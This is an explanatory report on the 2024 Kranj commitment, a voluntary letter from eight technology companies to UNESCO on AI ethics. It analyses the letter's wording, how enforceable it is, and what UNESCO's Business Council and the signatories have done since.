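# The 2024 Kranj commitment: eight technology companies and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

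## What is the Kranj commitment, and how did it come about?

The Kranj commitment is a two-page letter in which seven companies and one trade association promised to work with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, on ethical artificial intelligence (AI). The signatories were Microsoft, Mastercard, Salesforce, Telefónica, LG AI Research, Lenovo, INNIT and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators. They signed it in February 2024 at UNESCO's second Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held at Brdo pri Kranju, an estate outside the Slovenian town of Kranj.

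According to *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies*, by the press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, the letter's title begins "Commitment of Private Sector Companies to collaborate with UNESCO". The letter is a voluntary pledge, a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. It refers to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), a non-binding text that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021.

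### The forum and the date of the signing

Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation organised the forum on 5 and 6 February 2024. The Slovenian government, in *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counted more than 600 participants from almost 70 countries. LG AI Research (2024) counted over 500 from 67 countries and said most of the delegations came from developing countries. Speakers from Morocco, Somalia and Jamaica, among others, worried about a lack of data, infrastructure and trained people, while those from the United States, Britain, Western Europe and East Asia talked more about managing risk. According to LG, the organisers invited companies because good governance makes sense only if somebody carries it out.

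Accounts differ on whether the companies signed on Monday 5 or Tuesday 6 February 2024. The Slovenian press agency STA, in *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024), gave the day as Tuesday. An AFP report in African Insider (2024) gave it as Monday and reproduced a post of 5 February in which Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, wrote that the eight had signed "today". Prensa Latina's *UNESCO and 8 global tech firms agree upon AI ethics* also gave Monday. The announcement was almost certainly not made on Tuesday. *Eight tech firms vow to build more ethical AI* (2024), from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, reports a Monday pledge, and its time stamp corresponds to about 3 a.m. on Tuesday in Slovenia.

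STA's date probably reflects the forum's business panel, which met on Tuesday afternoon. The companies "reaffirmed their commitment to ethical standards" there, according to *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge*, from Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation. LG AI Research links a signing ceremony to the corporate session. Monday 5 February is therefore the better date for the agreement, though some of the ceremony may have followed on Tuesday.

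### What the Recommendation is

UNESCO's recommendations are not binding in international law, though its conventions can be. States are still "politically and morally obliged" to implement the recommendations, according to *UNESCO instruments*, by the campaign group Right to Education. International lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning that they set expectations without creating enforceable legal duties. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asks member states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or whatever other measures suit their constitutions. Each state monitors its own progress and faces no penalty for doing nothing.

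In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked the director-general to prepare an international standard on AI ethics. In March 2020 Azoulay set up an expert group, which worked online as the pandemic closed borders. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) followed in September, and the 193 member states adopted the final version by acclamation on 23 November 2021. Digital Watch's *Microsoft, Salesforce, Lenovo, among eight tech firms adopting UNESCO's AI ethics framework* describes member states as ratifying it, but ratification applies to treaties, and the Recommendation is not one.

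UNESCO's *AI Ethics*, the press release that announced the Kranj letter, calls the Recommendation the world's first and still its only normative framework on AI. This is an overstatement, because the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had already adopted its own AI principles in May 2019. The UNESCO text stands out for its reach. UNESCO wrote that, by February 2024, more than 50 countries were working to put it into practice.

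The Recommendation has three layers. Its values are ideals, its principles spell out those ideals for AI, and its policy areas turn them into actions for governments.

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Four values | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | Proportionality and "do no harm"; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness and literacy; governance that includes many stakeholders and adapts over time |
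| Eleven policy areas | Ethical impact assessment; governance and stewardship; data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

Much of this is general, and the drafters knew that the principles could conflict. For example, explaining how a system works may expose private data or weaken the system's security. The drafters call for such conflicts to be assessed case by case, and any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate. The text covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", from research to disposal. The drafters chose not to set a single definition of AI because they thought it would become outdated.

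A few provisions are much more specific. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Humans should, as a rule, make life-and-death decisions, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, and should be able to learn the reasons for the decision if it affects their rights.

### What it asks of states and of companies

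The Recommendation is addressed mainly to states, both as users of AI and as the authorities that regulate it. Almost every paragraph in the policy areas opens with a phrase such as "Member States should". Governments should write liability rules, investigate and redress harm, protect personal data, keep markets competitive and train judges, among many other things. The "main action" is for states to put effective measures in place and ensure that companies, universities and civil society adhere to them. Most of the Recommendation therefore applies to companies through whatever their governments decide to enact.

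Some paragraphs do name companies directly. Together with states, they should develop due diligence, which is the continuing work of finding, preventing and remedying the harm that a company's activities may cause. The model here is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, an earlier soft-law text. Companies should also:

- monitor their AI systems through every phase of use, including the algorithms, the data and the people involved;
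- tell users when a product or service relies on AI, and give those whose rights a decision affects access to a member of staff who can review and correct it;
- assess and reduce the environmental impact of their systems, including energy use and the extraction of raw materials;
- support research into safety and security risks;
- keep to the ethical standards of the country where they develop a system when they export it to countries that have none.

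In a closing paragraph, the Recommendation then asks states and "all other stakeholders" to respect the whole set of values and principles and to take "all feasible steps" to carry out the policy recommendations. A company that promises to follow the Recommendation is therefore adopting a text written mostly for governments. A software firm has nothing definite to do under large parts of it, such as those on public budgets for gender equality or school curricula on AI ethics. The parts on due diligence, testing and monitoring apply to companies far more easily.

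### The Ethical Impact Assessment

The Recommendation's main practical instrument is the Ethical Impact Assessment, a procedure for examining how an AI system affects people and society. It should weigh benefits as well as risks, and lead to measures that prevent, reduce and monitor those risks. The assessors look at human rights, above all those of marginalised and vulnerable people, and at labour rights, the environment and wider social effects. The procedure includes privacy impact assessments and should apply a gender perspective throughout. A human rights impact assessment, by comparison, covers only the effects of a product or activity on human rights.

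If a system may put human rights at risk, those responsible for it should test it broadly before it reaches the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. Monitoring should continue once people are using the system, especially in public services and wherever it deals directly with the public. The procedure should allow outside review and citizen participation. The results should be open to the public "where appropriate", which leaves a good deal of discretion to whoever runs the assessment.

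Under the Recommendation, governments are also the ones who should adopt a regulatory framework for such assessments, "particularly for public authorities", so a private firm has no duty to carry one out unless its own state imposes that duty. In 2021 the member states left UNESCO to develop the methodology, along with guidance and training materials, and a separate "readiness assessment" that a country can use to gauge how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation.

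### The eight signatories

The signatories' business with AI varies a great deal. Microsoft was the largest AI company among them. It sells AI through its cloud service, and at the forum its representatives pointed to the free tools it offers customers who deploy AI, including one for impact assessment. LG AI Research, the laboratory of South Korea's LG Group, builds its own models, including EXAONE, a large multimodal model (one that handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images). Salesforce sells cloud software that companies use to manage their dealings with customers, and it markets that software as AI.

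The others mainly use AI or supply equipment for it. Lenovo makes computers and servers. Mastercard runs a payment network and relies on AI to spot fraud; in Slovenia it stressed its policy that customers own, control and benefit from their data. Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications group, says it was among the first companies in the world to adopt AI principles. INNIT is a food-technology firm from Silicon Valley that Media Rights Agenda describes as an "eating technology" company.

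The GSMA is a lobby group for mobile operators worldwide. Its AI for Impact programme helps members deploy data-driven products while following ethical and privacy principles. An association's signature does not automatically commit its members, and Telefónica, a mobile operator, signed in its own name.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic did not sign. This is a large gap because the letter opens with a warning about "rapidly proliferating generative AI models", and OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude were among the best known of these in early 2024. Microsoft, which did sign, was a major investor in OpenAI and sold its models, but OpenAI had trained them.

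### Earlier agreements and the "first time" claim

UNESCO's press release said the letter was the first time "companies have engaged with the United Nations in this area". This is not literally true, because three of the signatories had already done so.

Telefónica had signed a letter of intent with UNESCO in Madrid on 25 May 2022, six months after the Recommendation's adoption. Telefónica (2022) announced that the two had undertaken to promote and implement the Recommendation through joint projects, including a business council for Ibero-America, the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking world. The council was to follow up the Recommendation and spread good practice, and Telefónica would lead it with UNESCO and other large companies from the region. By the time of the Kranj forum, Microsoft and Telefónica were chairing a Business Council for Ethics of AI.

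The GSMA was next to form a partnership with UNESCO. They signed the agreement at the GSMA's Mobile 360 event in Mexico City, according to *Unlocking the power of ethical AI in sustainable development* (2023), a 16 January article by Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and John Giusti of the GSMA. The article doesn't date the signing, but *CLTD 2022* (2022), by the Mexican telecommunications regulator IFT, places the event between 29 November and 1 December 2022. The partners planned joint research, discussion forums and training for officials and companies in Latin America, and wider use of UNESCO's readiness and ethical impact assessments. The GSMA also agreed to join the Ibero-American council. In 2023, ministers, regulators and operators discussed ethical AI at a roundtable at the GSMA's Barcelona congress, according to the GSMA's *Ethical AI can solve big challenges* (2023).

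LG AI Research signed its own letter of intent in Seoul on 24 November 2023, ten weeks before the Kranj commitment. This was UNESCO's first partnership with a Korean company on AI ethics. LG AI Research said the plans included open online courses, public events, and work to promote the Recommendation and its assessment tools.

All three agreements were with UNESCO and concerned the same Recommendation as the Kranj letter. Microsoft was also already working with UNESCO as co-chair of the Business Council, so at least half of the eight companies were UNESCO partners before the forum in Slovenia. Salesforce became a partner at the forum, where it and UNESCO ratified an agreement. UNESCO announced that partnership separately.

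An even earlier example is the UN Global Compact, which companies have been able to join since 2000 by pledging to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment. The Compact was not about AI, so it counts against UNESCO's sentence only if "this area" means corporate responsibility in general.

UN News' *World News in Brief* made a narrower claim that holds up better, calling the letter the "first commitment of its kind to the UN". Each of the three earlier agreements was between UNESCO and a single organisation, and much of their content was training, events and promotion. In Kranj, companies from several industries signed the same text about how they would design, buy, sell and use AI.

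## What does the letter require of the signatories?

The signatories make one specific promise in the letter, to collaborate with UNESCO. The other clauses state their beliefs about AI and companies' responsibilities. The most detailed public account of the wording is Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics*, which quotes some passages and paraphrases others. The clause-by-clause reading below relies on that account, so the exact verbs in the paraphrased clauses are uncertain.

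| Subject of the clause | What the signatories did | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks of AI | Recognised both | Acknowledgement |
| The Recommendation's values and principles | Welcomed the member states' commitment to them | Acknowledgement |
| Incentives, investment and governance tools | Agreed on the need to create them, through public and private action | Responsibility |
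| Human rights | Agreed that businesses share the duty to guarantee and respect them | Responsibility |
| Due diligence | Agreed that it must happen and must lead to timely measures | Responsibility |
| Assessment before and after release | Called the first essential but insufficient, and recognised the need for the second | Acknowledgement |
| Safe products that comply with UNESCO's principles | Accepted that this is their responsibility | Responsibility |
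| Work with UNESCO | Committed to collaborate | Promise |

### Risks and values

The signatories saw "enormous opportunities" in AI for productivity, growth and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They also saw a serious risk of harm when companies release it without proper guardrails. The harms they named were wider inequality, discrimination, disinformation and hate speech at scale, cyber-attacks, fraud and violations of privacy. AI could also upend the protection of intellectual property, including authors' copyright, and erode democratic norms.

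On values, the signatories "welcomed" the commitments that UNESCO's member states had made in 2021, which is weaker than making the same commitments themselves. They also described the Recommendation's values and principles as the basis of an international consensus, which concerns the text's standing more than their own plans.

### Human rights and due diligence

The clauses on responsibility are stronger. The signatories agreed that all "social actors", including businesses, public bodies, civil society groups and universities, have a duty to guarantee and respect human rights. The duty covers buying and using AI as well as designing and selling it, so a company can't escape it by buying its systems from somebody else. However, the clause doesn't divide this duty among them. If a bank buys a biased model, it is unclear how much responsibility falls on the bank and how much on the developer.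 UNESCO's Recommendation at least ties each party's responsibility to its role in the system's life cycle.

The signatories agreed that companies must identify the adverse effects of AI and take timely measures to "prevent, mitigate, or remedy" them, "in line with domestic legislation". The last phrase may mean only that companies should obey national law while they do this work. It could also mean that they need to do only what national law requires, in which case the due diligence clause adds very little in a country without AI legislation. The Recommendation refers to both national and international law, which leaves less room for the second reading.

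The Recommendation also asks companies to "account for" how they deal with their effects on human rights. The letter, at least as summarized, has no such step, so a signatory could carry out the due diligence it describes without publishing anything. The Council of Europe's *Relevant non-binding instruments* puts more weight on openness. It says states should encourage AI businesses, and where appropriate require them, to be transparent enough to "know and show" that they respect human rights.

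### Testing before and after release

The signatories called due diligence "an ethical minimum which must be upheld" because AI systems keep changing after release. Developers add features, fix newly discovered risks and sometimes continue to train a model that customers already use, so the results of tests done before release may no longer apply.

The signatories judged ex-ante assessment, or testing before a product reaches the market, to be essential but insufficient. They wrote that they were "conscious of the need to establish and maintain" ex-post assessments, which examine risks after deployment, and ways to reduce those risks. The technical reasoning is sound and is probably the most useful part of the letter. But this wording doesn't commit the companies to doing either, and it includes no schedule or method.

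### Is collaboration the only promise?

The letter's title supports that reading, since in it the companies commit "to collaborate with UNESCO to build an ethical and responsible Artificial Intelligence". Media Rights Agenda also calls collaboration the "specific commitment". Telefónica had promised more in its 2022 letter of intent, which covered implementing the Recommendation as well as promoting it.

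Two signatories have described the Kranj letter in broader terms. LG AI Research called it a joint declaration to work with UNESCO, but added that the companies had pledged "practical steps" to minimise the risks of AI. Lenovo's chief executive, Yuanqing Yang, wrote in the company's *2023/24 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* that "we committed to UNESCO's Recommendation". A later Lenovo sustainability report lists the pledge among the "external commitments" that the company's AI policy aligns with.

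Digital Watch's account also includes work on the Ethical Impact Assessment and on regional regulation, neither of which appears in the summary of the letter. The account may combine the letter with the work of the Business Council, which LG describes as a platform for developing such assessment tools.

The clause about products is the strongest candidate for a second promise. In it, the signatories accepted that, as companies that develop, use, buy and sell AI, they have a responsibility to ensure that their products meet safety standards and comply with UNESCO's essential principles. This comes close to a promise, and a critic could fairly hold a signatory to it, but it is hard to apply because the clause doesn't name any safety standards. The Recommendation treats such standards as future work, asking states and international organisations to develop "measurable, testable levels of safety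 and transparency" so that someone can determine whether a system complies.

Even the promise to collaborate is loose. A company could arguably keep it by attending a yearly meeting or by lending UNESCO a team of engineers.

### What the letter leaves out

The summary of the letter mentions none of the following:

- a deadline for any action;
- a metric for progress;
- a duty to report, to UNESCO or to the public;
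- a named body to verify what the companies do;
- a complaint route for people harmed by a signatory's AI;
- a sanction for breaking the commitment;
- an exit clause.

This is not conclusive, because a summary can omit things. But a sanction or an outside verifier would have been the most newsworthy part of a two-page letter, and UN News, LG AI Research and Digital Watch do not mention one either. The missing exit clause matters least because, with no end date and no penalty, a signatory that lost interest could stop complying.

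The Recommendation calls for audits, protection for whistle-blowers and company procedures for remedying harm. The signatories praised the Recommendation, but there is no sign that they adopted these measures themselves.

### How the press release differs

UNESCO's press release described a much firmer agreement than the letter, in which businesses share a duty with the rest of society. According to Media Rights Agenda, UNESCO said that the agreement "compels" the companies to "fully play their role in guaranteeing human rights". UN News shortened this to say that it "compels companies to fully guarantee human rights", which makes them responsible for the whole result and not only for their part.

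"Compels" is the wrong word in either version. Nobody can compel a company under a text with no enforcement procedure.

The press release presented the companies as agreeing to "apply" the Recommendation, and UN News reported a pledge to "integrate the values and principles" when designing and deploying AI. The letter's clause about products partly supports these descriptions, but they overstate the commitment, because the signatories agreed to no specific action under any of the Recommendation's policy areas. Azoulay said that the companies had given "the same concrete commitment" as the member states, but the states had adopted a text that recommends laws, regulators and remedies, while the companies had welcomed that text and offered to work with UNESCO.

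UNESCO's account of due diligence is closer to the letter, and UN News even kept the qualification about domestic legislation.

### Could anyone enforce it?

The letter is neither a treaty nor a law, and a court would probably not enforce it as a contract. Courts generally look for definite terms and an intention to be legally bound, and the word "collaborate" is fairly vague.

Consumer-protection law offers another route, because it bans companies from misleading their customers. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) deals directly with companies that break a code of conduct. Such a breach is misleading only if all of these conditions hold:

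1. The company has undertaken to be bound by the code.
2. The commitment is firm rather than "aspirational", and it is possible to verify whether the company has kept it.
3. The company tells consumers, in its marketing or sales, that the code binds it.
4. The average consumer is likely to make a different decision about a purchase as a result.

The Kranj letter would probably fail the second test, since most of its clauses contain nothing that can be verified. It may not even count as a code. The European Union defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that "defines the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound", and the letter defines very little behaviour. In Britain, the guidance *Unfair commercial practices* prohibits "failing to comply with requirements in a code of conduct", which presupposes that the code has requirements.

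A more relevant part of the EU directive bans deceptive information about "the extent of the trader's commitments" where this is likely to sway a purchase. A signatory could therefore break the law by falsely telling shoppers that it was legally bound by the Recommendation, even if it had kept every commitment in the letter. Lenovo's sentence is not an example, because it appeared in a corporate report and made no claim about legal force. EU rules are stricter for companies that never signed, because a false claim to have signed a code of conduct is unfair in all circumstances.

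US law is less strict about the form of a promise. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, an article by the US law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC could use this power against AI companies that break voluntary pledges. Vague wording would not necessarily protect them, because the agency looks at the overall message to an ordinary consumer. The firm points to hundreds of FTC cases over privacy policies, but concedes that most were settled and so did not test the argument in court.

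The FTC has warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wants it to enforce existing law against AI companies as it would against any others. In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed two companies that had not signed the letter, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

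These powers concern what companies tell their customers, but the signatories made their promise to UNESCO. The FTC would probably need to show that a signatory had used the letter to win customers' trust, and that the claim mattered to those customers' choices. Few people choose a payment card because of a letter to UNESCO, so a case based on the Kranj commitment alone looks unlikely in the United States too.

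### A hypothetical example: fraud scoring

A hypothetical payments company has signed the letter and is about to launch a model to detect fraud. The figures here are also invented. The model gives each card purchase a risk score, and the company declines any that score above a cut-off. It declines 1% of genuine purchases by most customers but 3% of those by recent immigrants, whose short payment histories make ordinary spending look unusual.

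The signatories called testing before launch essential, so the company should look for this gap. An overall accuracy figure would hide it, so the company would have to compare error rates between groups, which may require personal data it doesn't hold. The letter has no rule about which groups to compare, how large a gap is acceptable or whether a bad result should delay the launch. A higher cut-off would spare more genuine customers but let more fraud through, and the company would choose the balance. The Recommendation is only slightly more definite. Under it, the company should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory outcomes.

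After launch, the company retrains the model as criminals change their methods, and the error rate for immigrants rises to 5%. Ex-post assessment is meant to catch such changes, but it is difficult here because the company often won't learn that a declined purchase was genuine unless the customer complains. The letter doesn't specify how often to check or whether each update needs a new test. The company could use the Ethical Impact Assessment, which UNESCO says covers both stages, but the summary of the letter doesn't require it to.

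Once the company finds the harm, it should take "timely" measures to prevent, mitigate or remedy it. It could argue that a correction within six months is timely. Because of the word "or", it could also fix the model and offer nothing to the customers it had already turned away. Under the Recommendation, those customers should have an effective remedy for discrimination. They should also get a meaningful explanation if the effect on them is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. A single declined coffee purchase probably wouldn't require an explanation, but repeatedly declined rent payments might.

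In the United States, the repair could raise a legal question, because in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which changing an AI system's outputs to avoid liability under certain state laws might be deceptive. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the agency cited a Colorado law on discriminatory outcomes. It is unclear whether such a policy would cover fraud scores, which customers never see.

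The company would decide for itself at every stage whether it had done enough. The letter gives UNESCO no evident power to inspect the model or order a change. A customer whose card was wrongly declined would have to complain to the company or rely on national laws on discrimination, data protection and consumer rights, where they exist.

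## What have UNESCO and the signatories done since?

UNESCO and several signatories have kept working together since February 2024, mostly through the Business Council for Ethics of AI (the Business Council). The letter has had little visible follow-up. No other company appears to have signed it, and UNESCO does not appear to have published a progress report on it.

### The Business Council

The Business Council is a group of companies that UNESCO brings together to put the Recommendation into practice. It is older than the letter, and Microsoft and Telefónica were already its co-chairs when they signed. UNESCO's press release on the signing gave the Council three tasks:

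- strengthen technical skills in AI ethics;
- design the Ethical Impact Assessment tool and put it into use;
- contribute to regional AI regulation.

The assessment tool is the most substantial of these, because it could give companies a common way to test their products against the Recommendation.

Joining the Council and signing the letter are separate acts. LG AI Research did both at the forum and reported them separately, while Salesforce joined the Council under its own agreement with UNESCO. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, and Grupo Bimbo, a Mexican bakery group, belong to the Council but were not among the eight signatories.

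Some signatories seem to have joined the Council late or not at all. Telstra described itself as the sixth organisation to join. LG had named five members at the forum (Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce, the GSMA and itself), so Lenovo, Mastercard and INNIT had probably not joined when Telstra did. Lenovo has joined since, according to a membership list from Quanam (2026), a Uruguayan technology firm. It is unclear whether Mastercard has joined. Telefónica's *A digital and sustainable economy through artificial intelligence* includes it among companies that "have recently signed up" to an alliance with UNESCO, which could mean either the Council or the letter. INNIT is on none of these lists.

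The Council has published very little. Telstra's announcement still described the assessment tool as something members would work on. UNESCO does have an Ethical Impact Assessment. UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that it was piloting the tool in 18 countries with support from the European Commission, but its partners in those pilots are governments. There is no sign that the Council has designed a version for companies, or that any signatory has published an assessment of its own product using UNESCO's method.

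The best-documented meeting of Council members took place in Montevideo in October 2024, during a summit on AI ethics for Latin American and Caribbean ministers. Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce, Lenovo and the GSMA took part. According to Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, the participants agreed on a call to action for governments and companies to publicise AI training, support people who take it and help them find work afterwards. The companies also offered existing resources, such as Salesforce's free online training platform.

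This work is useful, but it has little to do with the due diligence described in the letter. A free AI course may help a bank clerk find a better job, but it won't show whether the bank's credit model discriminates.

Ministers at the same summit adopted a regional roadmap to carry out within 12 months, with a progress review every six months. The companies' call to action had no such timetable, at least in Telefónica's account.

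By 2026 UNESCO was describing the Council more modestly. In the foreword to the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), Lidia Brito, a UNESCO assistant director-general, called it a platform where companies exchange experience and spread good practice. She urged large companies to share their governance tools with smaller ones, but didn't mention an assessment tool from the Council.

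### The Uruguayan chapter

The Council's most concrete new development is a national branch in Uruguay, the first in Latin America. According to Quanam, UNESCO chose the country as a pilot for the region. The branch's board took office in March 2026, and the branch launched publicly in Montevideo in May. *Uruguay a la vanguardia de una gobernanza ética de la IA* (Balsa, 2026) dates the launch to 24 May, but it was probably slightly earlier, since 24 May was a Sunday and El Observador had covered the new council by 23 May.

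The Uruguayan Chamber of Information Technologies leads the branch, and Quanam holds the vice-presidency. The other board members come from Microsoft, the telecommunications company Tigo and its state-owned competitor ANTEL. Microsoft is the only Kranj signatory on the board. Tigo's representative, Leticia Lago, spoke for Telefónica Uruguay at the 2024 meeting, before Telefónica sold that business to Tigo's parent company.

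The branch planned to use 2026 to bring AI ethics into everyday business operations, build technical skills and make Uruguay a regional reference point, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council* (2026). It also planned to send representatives to a regional summit in the Dominican Republic and to UNESCO's forum in Riyadh. These aims are broad and have no published targets. The branch is less than a year old, so its lack of results so far is little guide to whether it will work. Its main advantage over the letter is that it reaches local firms, while most of the Kranj signatories were multinationals.

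### What each signatory has done

Six of the eight signatories have taken some relevant step since the signing. None of these steps clearly resulted from the letter, and most continue earlier work.

| Signatory | Activity since the signing | Did it start before February 2024? | Link to UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | AI principles approved by the board; governance model; published case study | Largely; first principles date from 2018 | Recommendation and Council |
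| LG AI Research | Annual accountability reports; online course | Yes, including plans for the course | Recommendation, Council and 2023 partnership |
| Microsoft | Co-chairs the Council; sits on the Uruguayan board | Yes; internal governance dates from 2018–19 | Recommendation and Council |
| Salesforce | Joined the Council; offered AI training | Joined at the forum itself | Recommendation and Council |
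| Lenovo | Joined the Council; cited UNESCO in company reports | Apparently not | Letter, Recommendation and Council |
| GSMA | Roadmap and training on responsible AI | Partly; UNESCO partnership dates from 2022 | Council and earlier partnership |
| Mastercard | None found | – | – |
| INNIT | None found | – | – |

The European Union's AI Act is another possible reason for much of this activity. Ambassadors of the EU's member states endorsed the final text on 2 February 2024, three days before the Kranj signing, and the Act entered into force that August. It applies to companies that sell or use AI in the EU, including those based elsewhere. It requires risk management before release and monitoring afterwards for systems it classes as high-risk, which is similar to what the signatories said about ex-ante and ex-post assessment. A large company with European customers therefore had good reason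 to write AI policies and train its staff in 2024, even if it had not signed the Kranj commitment.

#### Telefónica

Telefónica has the fullest public record. It adopted its first AI principles in 2018, and its *Positioning Artificial Intelligence innovation ethics and regulation* (2023) described them as "internally binding" on the design, development and use of AI. Its board approved AI principles in 2024. The company has also approved a governance model for AI products and services, which it says will extend the principles to suppliers and partners.

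The timing makes it hard to credit the letter with Telefónica's governance model. Telefónica called the model's approval recent in the same article that reported other companies signing up with UNESCO, so the approval probably came within months of the Kranj forum. A company of that size would normally need longer to draft and agree such a model. As a Spanish company, Telefónica also had to prepare for the AI Act.

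Telefónica is the only signatory in the case studies in *Responsible AI in practice*. The report draws on the AI Company Data Initiative (AICDI), a survey of corporate AI governance that the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO. One case study covers Telefónica's AI governance. Two others, on AI skills training and the environment, cover Telefónica alongside companies that did not sign the letter, such as BASF and TELUS.

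The AICDI is based on the Recommendation, so the case study does connect Telefónica's practices with UNESCO's text. It is weaker evidence of how well those practices work, because the report relies on companies' public disclosures and its co-publisher, UNESCO, chose Telefónica to help lead the Business Council. An outside audit of one of Telefónica's AI systems would be more convincing.

#### LG AI Research

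LG AI Research has continued to publish an annual report on how it applies its AI ethics principles, which is more than the letter appears to require. It presented one of these reports at the Kranj forum, so the practice predates the letter. The report had reached its third edition by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action* (2026), which appears to be a machine-written summary of a panel discussion.

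LG is also developing a free-to-join online course with UNESCO on "ethics by design", which means considering ethical questions from the start of a project. The course should teach developers to:

- recognise common risks early;
- ask better questions during development;
- document their decisions;
- assess how a system affects different groups of people.

UNESCO's online course with LG is its clearest joint product with a signatory, and it could help developers carry out the assessments that the letter calls for. But LG's November 2023 agreement with UNESCO already included online courses, so this one would probably have gone ahead without the letter. It was still in preparation in February 2026, more than two years after that agreement. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives LG another reason to document how it manages risk.

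#### Microsoft and Salesforce

Microsoft remains co-chair of the Business Council. At the February 2026 panel, its representative Hector Duroir described a system in which staff flag sensitive uses of AI and pass high-risk cases to an ethics committee. He said the company draws on both the OECD's principles and UNESCO's Recommendation. Microsoft set out its AI principles in 2018 and created its Office of Responsible AI in 2019, before the Recommendation existed, so it can't have been the reason for creating the system, though it may have influenced later changes.

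One of Microsoft's newer projects is in India, where it is working with non-profit groups on safety tests that reflect local cultures, since translating English tests can miss local meanings. This fits the Recommendation's concern for cultural diversity. Duroir presented the project alongside a set of Indian voluntary commitments on AI in several languages, and the summary doesn't connect it with the Kranj letter.

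Salesforce made more specific promises when it joined the Council than it did in the letter. UNESCO announced that the partnership would include promoting the Recommendation to other companies, running awareness campaigns and "conducting impact assessments", but didn't specify which products Salesforce would assess or whether it would publish the results. Salesforce took part in the Montevideo meeting, but there is no public sign that it has carried out an impact assessment under the partnership.

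#### Lenovo, the GSMA, Mastercard and INNIT

Of the signatories, Lenovo has most clearly included the pledge in its own sustainability reports. Investors and customers can therefore ask the company about it, but the reports don't show that Lenovo changed its AI policy because of the pledge. In Montevideo, Lenovo also presented a tool for translating sign language and a laboratory that supports non-profits using AI for education and climate work.

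In September 2024, the GSMA launched a roadmap that mobile operators can use to judge how responsibly they handle AI. It presented the roadmap in Montevideo the following month, along with training for governments and companies. The roadmap built on earlier work, including a playbook on responsible AI that Telstra co-wrote. Launching it was probably the most relevant thing the GSMA could do, since it gives members a common method. No evidence directly connects the roadmap with the letter.

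No documented step by Mastercard or INNIT cites the letter or the Recommendation. Mastercard's policy on customer data predates the signing. Both companies may have done relevant work without publicising it or mentioning UNESCO. The letter doesn't require companies to report, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports nothing has kept its promise.

### Has UNESCO followed up the letter?

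Azoulay called on other technology companies to follow "these first eight", but there is no evidence that any others have signed. Companies that wanted to work with UNESCO on AI ethics after February 2024 seem to have joined the Business Council instead. That may be a better arrangement, since a council can hold meetings and take on new tasks, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for the letter.

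UNESCO held its third Global Forum in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, with more than 1,200 participants from 88 countries. It launched two networks there, one for the authorities that supervise AI and another for civil society and universities, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* (2025). Neither network was a follow-up to the companies' commitment. If UNESCO reviewed the commitment in Bangkok, it doesn't seem to have publicised the result.

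The fourth forum took place in Riyadh in September 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reports that more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, and that a closed ministerial meeting produced a joint statement. Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said the forum would explore how to turn ethical principles into practice. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that technology firms were among the participants but does not mention the Kranj letter.

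In her foreword to *Responsible AI in practice*, Brito wrote that the Council's members had "committed to operationalise the principles" of the Recommendation, but she didn't mention the letter or its signatories' progress. This omission is more significant because *Responsible AI in practice* is about how companies govern AI and would have been a natural place to report on the letter.

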